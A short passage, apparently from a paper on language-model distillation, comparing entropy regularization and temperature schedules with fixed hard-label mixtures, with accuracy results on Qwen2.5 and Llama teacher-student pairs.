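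However, much of the gain from mixing in hard labels may come from changing how confident the student is, which doesn't require a hard label. Entropy regularization, applied in the same way at every token, brought soft-target training to 54.5% on the Qwen2.5 pair and 25.3% on the Llama pair, each about a point higher than the fixed mixture. Changing the temperature during training also beat the fixed mixture on both pairs. Only the best adaptive mixture did better than these methods, by less than a point.
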